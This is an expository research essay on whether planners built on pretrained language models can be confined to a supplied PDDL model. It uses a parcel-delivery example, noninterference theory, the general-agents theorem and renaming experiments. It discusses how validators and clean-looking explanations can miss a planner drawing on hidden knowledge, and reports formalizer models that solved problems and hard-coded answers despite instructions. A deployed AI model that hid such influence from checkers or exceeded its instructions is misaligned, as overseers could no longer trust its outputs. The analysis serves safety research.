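# Whether planners built on pretrained language models can be confined to a supplied model

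## Language-model planners and the models they are given

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. A planning program works from a formal description of the task, called the *supplied model*, which specifies the objects involved, the actions available, the rules those actions obey, and the goal. Classical planners, which dominated most of the field's history, had no other source of information. In the last few years researchers have also turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A *language-model planner* is a planning system in which a pretrained language model writes the plan or guides the search for it. Such a planner already contains many facts about the world, learned from its training text, before it is given a task.

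Some proposals for safe AI call for a planner that works only from the supplied model. Such a planner would have *confinement*, meaning that its output depends on the supplied model and the goal, and not on *outside knowledge*. Any dependence on outside knowledge is *leakage*. It isn't obvious that a language-model planner can be confined, or how anyone could tell if it was.

### A planning task, written out

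Most research planners read tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) defined the language in *PDDL*, a manual for a planning competition, so that competitors could try their programs on the same problems. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain without advising the planner, so a PDDL file states which actions are possible and what they do, but not which ones to choose.

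A task has two parts, a *domain* and a *problem*. The domain declares the types of object, the *predicates* (properties and relations that can be true or false, such as a van being at a place) and the actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the action is possible, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The problem names the particular objects, lists the facts that hold at the start (the *initial state*) and gives the goal.

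Suppose a firm has to get a parcel from a depot to a clinic, and two roads connect them. The heart of the supplied model might look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?v - van ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (link ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?v ?from)) (at ?v ?to)
                     (increase (total-cost) (distance ?from ?to))))

(:objects  van1 - van   parcel1 - parcel
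           depot river-road quarry-road clinic - place)
(:init     (at van1 depot)  (at parcel1 depot)
           (link depot river-road)   (link river-road clinic)
           (link depot quarry-road)  (link quarry-road clinic)
           (= (total-cost) 0))
(:goal     (at parcel1 clinic))
(:metric   minimize (total-cost))
```

Every link has a distance of 5. Two more actions, load and unload, move the parcel into and out of a van at the same place and add no distance. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the rules allow and that ends with the goal true. The plans with the shortest total distance, 10, have four steps: load the parcel, drive to either River Road or Quarry Road, drive on to the clinic, and unload.

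The supplied model contains nothing else about the roads. PDDL treats every fact missing from the initial state as false, and this domain has no predicate for flooding or traffic. The names carry no information either. The guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that predicates have "no intrinsic meaning" beyond what the actions and the initial state give them. The same is true of objects. If the firm renamed river-road to x17 throughout, a classical planner would have exactly the same problem to solve, but the problem would change for a language model because the word "river" appeared in its training data.

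### What a validator checks

A *validator* is a program that checks whether the supplied model allows each action in a plan and whether the plan reaches the goal. The usual one is VAL. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) presented it after a planning competition had settled what statements in PDDL2.1, a version of the planning language PDDL, mean.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, reduce the check to a few lines. Write M₁ for the set of facts true at the start and α₁, …, αₙ for the actions of the plan. The facts in Mᵢ must satisfy the precondition of αᵢ, and the next set of facts comes from removing what the action makes false and adding what it makes true:

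Mᵢ₊₁ = (Mᵢ − deletes(αᵢ)) ∪ adds(αᵢ)

The plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and Mₙ₊₁ satisfies the goal. In the River Road plan, the parcel can be loaded because it and the van are both at the depot. The van can make both drives because there is a link from the depot to River Road and another from River Road to the clinic. The loaded van is then at the clinic, so the parcel can be unloaded, which leaves the parcel where the goal requires it to be. The Quarry Road plan is valid for the same reasons.

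Validators can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found incorrect plans that VAL accepted and correct ones that made it crash. They therefore wrote a validator and proved, in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, that it agrees with the definition above. But even a perfect validator takes only the model and the plan as input, so it cannot check how the planner produced the plan.

Now suppose the names belong to real roads, and a language-model planner learned two facts about them in pretraining. River Road floods, and Quarry Road has lax inspections, so a van carrying illegal cargo would probably get through. The planner returns the Quarry Road plan. The flood risk may have tipped the choice, which most customers would welcome, or the lax inspections may have, which is much more worrying. Or neither fact may have affected it, since any planner has to break ties somehow. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa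 and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose classical search breaks ties in favour of the situation with the lower estimated remaining cost, then the one it added most recently.

The planner outputs the same four lines in all three cases, and the validator accepts them each time, so a valid plan does not show that the planner was confined to the supplied model. A plan that used River Road wouldn't show this either, since something else in the language model's training text might have led it to choose that road. A planner that used only the supplied model could still produce an invalid plan, for example by mistakenly sending the van down a link that doesn't exist.

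### How facts get into the weights

Nobody has to put the flooding of River Road into a language model on purpose. Developers pretrain a model by having it predict, across an enormous body of text, each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = −E Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here x is a text from the training collection, E is the average over such texts, and θ stands for the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the collection includes many local newspaper sentences that begin "River Road closed again after" and continue with "flooding", a model that gives that word a high probability has a lower loss on those sentences than one that doesn't. Training therefore pushes the weights towards encoding the fact that the road floods.

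Interpretability research locates much of these models' factual recall in their feed-forward (MLP) layers. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), such a layer first combines features of the input, such as those that together identify the Golden Gate Bridge, and a second set of weights then retrieves associated facts. If that is right, the string "river-road" in a PDDL file could bring up facts about flooding whether or not flooding is relevant to the task.

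Language models have room for many such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights could hold 200 to 400 billion bits. Li estimates that an institution's exact founding year takes about nine. Li also tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity, and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not store noticeably more facts per weight, but Li's repeated test about a hacking contest at a Chinese university suggests that they still covered more obscure material. In May 2024, GPT-4o identified the contest but invented its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from the 2023 edition.

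A given model may not know about a given road. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small open models, of 9 to 20 billion weights, to describe particular locations in Los Angeles and London. Without further training, two of the three did worse than a baseline that returned a description at random. The scores measured similarity to text from Airbnb listings, so some of the shortfall may be a matter of style, but it's hard to read the result as evidence of detailed street knowledge. According to *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), geographic recall improves with the size of the model and of its training text, but the recalled information is a compressed summary that is bound to be out of date. The road example is thus most realistic for a large model and a road that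 people have written about. Outdated knowledge can still do harm. If the council has since raised River Road above the flood line, a planner that avoids it because it used to flood is still leaking.

### Three jobs for a language model

In a planning system, a language model can write the plan, guide a search for one, or write the formal model itself. Outside knowledge can enter the plan in a different way in each role.

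The most direct way to plan with a language model is to have it write the plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models the PDDL files for 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, allowed them no tools, and checked every answer with the validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner in the comparison, a competition winner, solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred steps. Like most work of this kind, the experiment accepted any valid plan, and a long task can have a vast number of them. Wherever two continuations would both pass the validator, the model's choice between them can depend on knowledge from outside the PDDL files.

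When a language model guides a search, a conventional algorithm assembles the plan and the language model supplies a *heuristic*, a function that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal from any situation. The standard algorithm A\* repeatedly explores the situation with the lowest total of cost so far plus estimated remaining cost. If the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates, A\* is guaranteed to return a lowest-cost plan whenever a plan exists. In LeanPlan, a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for a whole domain and a proof that it is admissible, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. Pereira and colleagues obtained such heuristics for all thirteen domains they tried. On ten domains from a planning competition, LeanPlan solved 281 tasks, against 221 for a leading optimal planner.

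Outside knowledge can still affect which plan is chosen, despite this strong guarantee about cost. Suppose the true remaining cost is 5 when the loaded van has reached either road, and a heuristic estimates 5 for River Road and 4 for Quarry Road. The heuristic never overestimates, so a correct proof of admissibility exists. But A\* computes 5 + 5 = 10 for the river route and 5 + 4 = 9 for the quarry route, so it explores the quarry route first. When the search reaches the clinic that way, the total is 10, level with the river route, and a tie rule like LeanPlan's favors the lower remaining estimate, which is zero at the clinic. The planner returns the Quarry Road plan, which is provably optimal but was chosen over an equally good plan because of a preference built into the heuristic. LeanPlan leaves less room for this than a system that consults a language model during the search, because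 its agent writes the heuristic from the domain and some training tasks, and no language model takes part once a new task arrives.

The remaining job is writing the formal model. A person describes the task in ordinary language, the language model translates the description into PDDL, and a classical planner finds a plan. Researchers call a language model used this way a *formalizer*. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports usable plans for 89.6% of its test problems with a formalizer that checks and revises its own output, compared with at most 74.5% for language models that wrote plans directly. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, 2026), two language models built 2,550 problems piece by piece through software tools, with the rules of each domain given in advance. Between 98% and 100% of the results matched the correct formal problem.

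With a formalizer, outside knowledge can end up inside the model. A formalizer with flood reports in its training text could leave out the link to River Road, or give it a distance of 8. The classical planner would then be fully confined to a model that outside knowledge had already altered. Saraiva and Kirste would have caught this because they had a correct version of every problem to compare against, but a firm that uses a formalizer because it has no formal model lacks such a version.

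The division of labour is also less strict than diagrams of these systems show, because a language model meant only to formalise a problem occasionally writes the plan as well. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 outputs from three models instructed to formalise a problem and leave the solving to a program. In 85% of cases the model's written reasoning did some of the solving. Most of the resulting programs still worked out the answer afresh, but about 9% of those that ran took some or all of it from the reasoning, including 47 that had the answer written into the code.

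Confinement is a clearer question when the language model writes the plan or guides the search, because the supplied model is then a definite one that comes from another source.

### Checked plans and unconfined planners

Confinement is attractive because people can read a supplied model. An auditor can go through its objects and rules and ask what a plan might do with them. This audit covers everything a plan could exploit, but only if the planner has no other knowledge to draw on, such as knowledge of the inspections on Quarry Road.

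Much of the interest in formal models as a safety measure falls under *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the delivery task, a toy version of this setup, the PDDL file is the world model and the validator is the verifier. The specification might combine the goal with a requirement that the van never enter a closed road.

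This framework does not require confinement. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it does not depend on how the AI system at its core was produced, or on any methods for containing that system. If the verifier can establish that the output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. Checking a plan against a model limits what the plan may do within the model, but not what the planner knew when producing it.

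Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that the fault in the road example lies with the world model. Their definition requires the world model to cover every potential effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. If inspections matter to safety, the model should include them, and the verifier can then account for them whatever the planner knows. This works only for effects the modellers foresee. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will contain errors, and give a simple way to allow for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 82% when ε is 1% and n is 20. But a planner with outside knowledge may know where the model is wrong and choose its steps accordingly, which would make an ε estimated from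 ordinary plans too low. Confining the planner to the supplied model would address this problem by preventing it from using that knowledge.

### Why general-purpose models are the case to study

The recent history of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggests that people will mostly use general planners with formal models, rather than special planners that might avoid the difficulty by never having learned about roads.

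The programme set out to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", a set of AI components that would model a system such as an electricity grid, state safety criteria for it, and prove that an AI controller met them. ARIA earmarked £18 million for the machine-learning part. The resulting planners would still have had outside knowledge, because all three AI components in the programme director's plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), were to be built on pretrained frontier models that developers would adapt by fine-tuning, distillation and similar methods.

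In November 2025 ARIA dropped that part of the programme. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team to develop the necessary abilities now seemed to him much less valuable, because he expected many of them to arrive soon "by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA chose to focus on the tools for modelling and verification, and to leave the AI that uses them to the frontier companies.

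Ammann, who had taken over as director, revised the thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change. Frontier AI had advanced faster than the original thesis assumed, so the £18 million went to tooling. Timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, events had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available.

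ARIA judged that specialised systems were no longer worth paying for when general ones were improving so quickly. This is one funder's judgement, though the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues are consistent with it. None of ARIA's reasons concerns confinement, and it had not tried and failed to build a planner without outside knowledge. Planning remains within the programme's scope. The applications Ammann describes include a planning tool whose recommendations carry guarantees "relative to a formal model", as in the delivery example. She also lists an open question about how much AI agents that nobody should trust blindly can help such programmes, and writes that the answer still depends on how aligned and reliable those agents are.

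## What confinement means and whether pretraining rules it out

Suppose the delivery planner returns the Quarry Road plan. Whether it leaked depends on what it would have returned if River Road had never flooded and inspections on Quarry Road had been strict. A definition of confinement therefore has to compare the planner's behaviour across possible worlds.

### Strict confinement

Write M for the supplied model, g for the goal, π for the plan, and W for the facts about the world that M leaves out. A planner is *strictly confined* if, for every M and g and for any two possible versions w and w′ of the outside facts,

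P(π | M, g, W = w) = P(π | M, g, W = w′)

The equation compares probabilities because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different plans. A strictly confined planner may choose Quarry Road 70% of the time, provided it would choose it just as often in a world where River Road stayed dry.

An equivalent condition uses *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Lecture slides from Boston University describe leaked information as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. For a planner this is

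I(π; W | M, g) = H(π | M, g) − H(π | M, g, W)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and everything after the bar is already known. Strict confinement means that I(π; W | M, g) = 0 for every assignment of probabilities to the possible worlds.

Suppose River Road is equally likely to be flood-prone or dry. The planner always takes Quarry Road in the flood-prone world and takes it half the time in the dry world. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in expects Quarry Road 75% of the time, so they have about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the plan. Someone who does know has no uncertainty in the flood-prone world and one bit in the dry world, for an average of 0.5 bits. The planner leaks the difference, about 0.31 bits. A planner would leak nothing if it took Quarry Road in both worlds or tossed a fair coin in both.

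The definition takes M as given because outside facts may reach the plan through M. If the council closes River Road and the firm deletes that link from M, the plan changes in response to the closure, but the planner has still used only the supplied model. Computer security has similar policies. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes an encryption controller in which messages may cross from one side to the other only through the encryption unit or, for headers, through a bypass. For a confined planner, M is the only channel through which outside facts may reach the plan.

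The comparison between worlds also has to include training. A finished planner's weights are fixed, and so are the facts that shaped them. If we consider only that planner, W has a single value, so the planner's mutual information with W is trivially zero. The useful comparison is with the planner that the same developers would have produced, by the same method, from the text of a different world. Nobody can run that experiment in full. One can sometimes prove from a system's design that its output would not have changed, but tests of a finished planner can only approximate the comparison.

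### Confined programs and noninterference

The term "confinement" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might write a file that the owner can read, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the message from changes in the system's performance.

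In a language-model planner the information travels the other way. It starts inside the program, and the customer wants to keep it out of the answer. Much of Lampson's analysis still applies. He pointed out that a program that performs badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The validator's acceptance of the Quarry Road plan is an example. He also held that confinement is a constraint one can impose on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program, so a language model full of outside knowledge might still work inside a confined system. His first requirement, that a confined program be memoryless and keep nothing from one call to the next, is harder to meet because a pretrained model brings what it learned in training to every call.

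Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the formal idea. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, one deletes all the first group's commands from the sequence, runs the system again, and checks that the second group's outputs are the same. For a program that computes a deterministic function f of a hidden input x and an open input z, Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the condition to one line:

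f(x₀, z) = f(x₁, z) for all x₀, x₁ and z

With W as the hidden input and M and g as the open ones, this is strict confinement for a planner that makes no random choices. Course material from Aarhus University (2025) cites a proof that a deterministic program leaks no information exactly when noninterference holds. It adds that this result gives meaning to the difference between zero and non-zero leakage, but not to differences between non-zero amounts.

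For programs that do make random choices, strict confinement requires each plan to have the same probability whatever the hidden input is, and not just the same set of possible plans. A weaker condition, called *nondeducibility*, requires only that an observer can never rule out any value of the hidden input. The Purdue slides show why this is too weak with an example in which a user who tries to read a secret file gets the true letter 99.9% of the time and a random letter otherwise. No letter is ever impossible, so the system satisfies nondeducibility, although the user can read nearly the whole file. A planner that took Quarry Road 99.9% of the time when River Road flooded, and half the time when it didn't, would satisfy it in the same way.

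### Valid plans and clean explanations

Confinement concerns what the planner would have returned had W been different, which no single plan or explanation can show. The Purdue slides make the general point that a monitor watching one execution of a program cannot enforce noninterference, because noninterference is a property of the program's behaviour on different inputs. Confinement is easy to confuse with two properties that are simpler to check. A validator can check from the plan and M whether the plan is valid, and a reader can check from the text whether the planner's stated reasoning is clean, meaning that it mentions only what is in M.

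Suppose that in the flood-prone world the planner writes "Both routes have a total distance of 10, so I will take Quarry Road", and in the dry world it writes the same sentence with River Road instead. Both plans are valid and neither explanation mentions flooding, yet the planner leaks a full bit when the two worlds are equally likely. A plan can also be confined even though the reasoning written before it is full of outside knowledge. For example, a planner might write a paragraph about flooding, then apply a fixed rule that takes the alphabetically first of the shortest routes, and so return Quarry Road in both worlds.

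Whether the planner is confined therefore depends partly on which of its products count as output. If a customer reads the explanation and acts on it, the paragraph about flooding is part of the output, and the planner is not confined to the supplied model.

### The impossibility argument

There is a short argument that no planner built on a pretrained model can be confined:

1. The training text depends on the world. If River Road had never flooded, the local newspaper would not have reported it.
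2. The weights depend on the training text, because training adjusts them to predict it.
3. Every plan depends on the weights, because the planner uses them to produce it.
4. So every plan depends on the world, including the facts that the supplied model leaves out.

In symbols, the text is C = c(W), the weights are θ = t(C), and the plan is π = p(M, g, θ). Substituting gives π = p(M, g, t(c(W))), so W appears in the formula for the plan.

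The premises are true, at least if dependence means that changing one thing can change the next. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because this kind of dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. One of the Purdue examples is a function that returns y + y if x is positive and 2 × y otherwise. The value of x decides which line runs, and that line produces the output, but the output is twice y whatever x is. Similarly, W can appear in the formula for the plan without affecting the plan.

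Goguen and Meseguer did not assume that interference is transitive. They criticised methods in their own field that join up every potential flow of information, because these methods produce many cases that cannot occur. The impossibility argument joins up potential flows in the same way.

The chain sets an upper limit on leakage. The data-processing inequality implies that I(π; W | M, g) ≤ I(θ; W | M, g), so a plan cannot carry more information about the world than the weights do. This limit is very high for a large model. But the inequality sets no lower limit, and the leakage could be zero in at least two ways.

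The simpler way is for the planner to use only methods that work in any world. Checking an action's preconditions, working backwards from a goal and running A\* are equally sound whether or not River Road floods. A model may well have learned these methods from its training text, but it would have learned the same ones from text written in a different world. If nothing else it learned affects the plan, the plan doesn't vary with W. So a planner's competence isn't in itself evidence of leakage.

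This reply depends on what W contains. Which textbooks people wrote is also a fact about the world, and a model that read more about deliveries than about elevators may plan deliveries better. If W includes such facts, a planner that solves a task in one world and fails in another is leaking. An auditor worried about inspections on Quarry Road could reasonably define W more narrowly, but the guarantee would then cover only the facts W includes.

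The other way is for a later stage of the system to compute its output from M and g alone. A language model could propose the Quarry Road plan because of the lax inspections, and a conventional program could then replace it with the alphabetically first shortest plan. The process is unconfined, since outside knowledge shaped the proposal, but the output is confined. The language model is redundant in this example. A\* with an admissible heuristic is a less trivial case. A heuristic like LeanPlan's speeds up the search, but the lowest total distance is 10 whichever heuristic the search uses, so the answer is confined if the customer asks only for that distance. If the customer asks for the plan, the answer may not be confined, because the heuristic may affect which of the equally short routes the search returns.

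Even so, information can still leak. Another function in the Purdue slides returns x × y / x, which equals y for ordinary non-zero values of x. When x is zero, the division fails, and the failure reveals that x is zero. A planning system that needs the language model's help to finish in time has a similar weakness. If the task is easy for the model in one world and hard in another, a missing or late answer leaks information even though every completed answer is the same. Lampson's remedy for such channels was to let the customer dictate what goes into them and have the supervising system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where that would be too inefficient, he suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry.

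### Skills mixed with facts

A defender of the impossibility argument can reply that "methods that work in any world" oversimplifies what a language model learns, because pretraining doesn't separate techniques from facts. A model that reads thousands of delivery accounts may pick up a habit of trying inland routes first, which is partly a search technique and partly a summary of where roads flood. In a drier world it would have learned a different habit. If most of its planning ability consists of such habits, the skill itself varies with W.

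How far this is true of actual models is an empirical question. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, note that models use knowledge and reasoning together, which makes their contributions hard to tell apart, though their results place knowledge mainly in the network's lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. The separation is rough, because they attribute to reasoning any accuracy a model gains by writing out its steps, and a model that answers directly may be reasoning too.

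The objection weakens the claim that a planner's competence is harmless. But it doesn't apply to a stage that computes its output from M and g alone, because such a stage removes the dependence on W no matter how thoroughly training mixed skills with facts.

### What the general-agents theorem proves

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment (*General agents contain world models*). This might seem to settle the matter in the defender's favour, because if planning well requires knowledge of the world, no competent planner could lack that knowledge.

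The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it arrives in state s′ with probability P. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice between sequences of up to that length. The agent is a fixed rule, called a *policy*, that takes the history so far and the goal and returns an action. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, where n is more than 1, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Then one can calculate from the policy alone an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

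|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If River Road is flooded on 10% of trips and an agent is optimal (δ = 0) for goals of depth up to 51, the estimated flood probability is within 0.06 of the true value. If the agent is optimal for goals of depth up to 201, the estimate is within 0.03.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a goal might be satisfied either by driving along River Road 50 times and finding it flooded at most r times, or by doing the same and finding it flooded more than r times. The agent must commit to one option, and a capable agent picks the likelier. It picks the second when r is 0 and the first when r is 50. It switches near the median number of floods, which is 5 if the true rate is 10%, so the switching point reveals the rate. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states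 and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The result depends on long-term goals. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can choose the next state optimally while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main theorem to agents that randomize their actions and to agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The extension assumes that goals refer to the real state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

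The theorem rules out a planner that is confined to an incomplete M and also close to optimal, over long and varied tasks, in a world where the missing facts matter. Its procedure recovers the flood rate because the agent's choices vary with that rate, which is leakage by definition if M omits flooding. People who want confinement therefore have to accept worse plans whenever M is wrong or incomplete in a way that matters.

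But a confined planner is meant to succeed according to M, which it receives as an input. The agents in the theorem receive only a history and a goal, so any information they have about their environment must already be in the policy. A classical planner together with M also forms a policy. This policy contains a world model because someone supplied M, so it satisfies the theorem's conclusion without any outside knowledge. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of the theorem in which the agent is close to optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model. Applied to a confined planner, it would recover M, including any mistakes in M.

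Nor does the theorem show that a language model has to absorb facts about real roads in order to learn to plan. It is about pursuing new goals in one fixed environment, while a language-model planner has to cope with a new environment in each supplied model. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. And the theorem would miss the leak in the delivery example. Two planners can do equally well according to M while one of them prefers Quarry Road because of its inspections, and the same error bound applies to both. (As written, the delivery task falls outside the theorem anyway: its links run one way, so the van can never return from the clinic.)

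### Renaming equivariance

Since nobody can retrain a planner in another world, a natural substitute is to hide which world the task comes from. In a *renaming test*, one replaces the names in M with meaningless ones, leaves the structure unchanged and compares the results. A planner that used only the structure should return the same plan with the new names in it. This property is *renaming equivariance*. If σ is a renaming that never gives two things the same name, and F is a planner that makes no random choices, it requires

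F(σM, σg) = σF(M, g)

If river-road is renamed x17 and quarry-road is renamed x42, a deterministic planner that chose quarry-road before must now choose x42. A planner that makes random choices must produce each renamed plan with the same probability as the original.

A planner can be strictly confined and still fail this condition. For example, a classical planner that breaks ties alphabetically chooses quarry-road over river-road, but after the renaming it chooses x17, which is River Road. This change of route requires no knowledge of either road, because the names and their alphabetical order are part of M. Picking the alphabetically first shortest plan is one way to ensure that the output depends on M and g alone.

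The conflict also affects planners that don't sort names. No planner can satisfy equivariance on the delivery task if it reads M as an unordered collection and always returns the same plan for the same input. The two roads have identical links and distances, so swapping their names leaves the same collection of facts. A planner that chose Quarry Road before the swap must therefore choose it again afterward, but equivariance requires it to change to River Road. A planner could satisfy equivariance by choosing between the roads with equal probability. It could also take whichever road the file lists first, although its choice would then change if someone reordered the lines. For a planner that sorts names, a fairer test uses only renamings that preserve alphabetical order.

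A planner can also satisfy the condition and still leak. Suppose the two drives are instead 4 and 6 by River Road, and 5 and 5 by Quarry Road, so both routes still total 10. A language model that knows the area might recognise the depot, the clinic and the road with the uneven split, and avoid that road because it floods. Such *re-identification* relies on the structure of the task, which renaming doesn't change. The planner avoids River Road whatever the road is called, so it is equivariant, but its choice still depends on a fact that M doesn't contain.

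## What planners do when names are scrambled or rules are hidden

Researchers mostly rename things in a task to test how much language models depend on the meanings of the words. Renaming is also an easy way to withhold outside knowledge from a planner. If the firm labels River Road "x17", the planner may be unable to connect it with anything it learned about floods. The experiments below are relevant to both uses.

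### Mystery Blocksworld

Much of this work goes back to *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2023), a set of planning tests for language models. Its main domain was Blocksworld, in which a single hand stacks coloured blocks on a table, one at a time. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 tasks, and an older OpenAI model solved 41. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that names such as "pickup" and "on-table" link a task to common-sense knowledge, so a model might succeed without really using the rules in the prompt. They added versions that replaced the names with misleading words or random strings.

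The version with misleading words became known as Mystery Blocksworld, and several well-known language models solved almost none of its problems. *EvoPlan* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 34% on ordinary Blocksworld and 0% with either misleading words or random strings. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), Claude 3.5 fell from 54.8% to zero. Feedback on errors raised GPT-4o's score to 69.5% on the ordinary version, but only to 3.8% on the mystery version. These results made it reasonable to think that the models had been relying on the meanings of the words.

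### Renaming 360 harder tasks

Newer models do much better. Corrêa and colleagues compared frontier models with classical planners on 360 tasks, and also ran a copy of each task with random strings in place of every action, predicate and object name. The tasks were far harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task.

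After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, down from 245 (5.7% fewer). GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 (25.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 (40.8%). The classical planners' scores did not change. The best of them solved 234 tasks, eleven fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro before renaming and three more after. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain the models solved before and after renaming.

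| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Did Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise the renamed domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 | Yes |
| Floortile | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 | Yes |
| Transport | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 | No |
| Miconic | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 | No |
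| Rovers | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 | No |
| Spanner | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 | No |
| All | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 | 157 → 93 | |

Stronger models tend to lose less performance when names are scrambled. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original tasks and none of the renamed ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12%. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, since the stronger Gemini 3 Pro lost 13%. Better models have come out since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the smallest loss today may well be below its 5.7%.

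Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few tasks within a domain could easily be chance. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks, and these gains would be hard to explain except by chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer of the renamed tasks and wrote substantially more reasoning on them, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of its failures may therefore have happened only because it ran out of tokens.

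### Recognising a task without its names

The last column of the table concerns re-identification, the main obstacle to using renaming for confinement. Gemini models show their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could see that Gemini 3.1 Pro often named the original domain of a renamed task. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, although every symbol was a random string. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting floor tiles), Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies), Miconic (running an elevator), Rovers (exploring a planet) or Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts).

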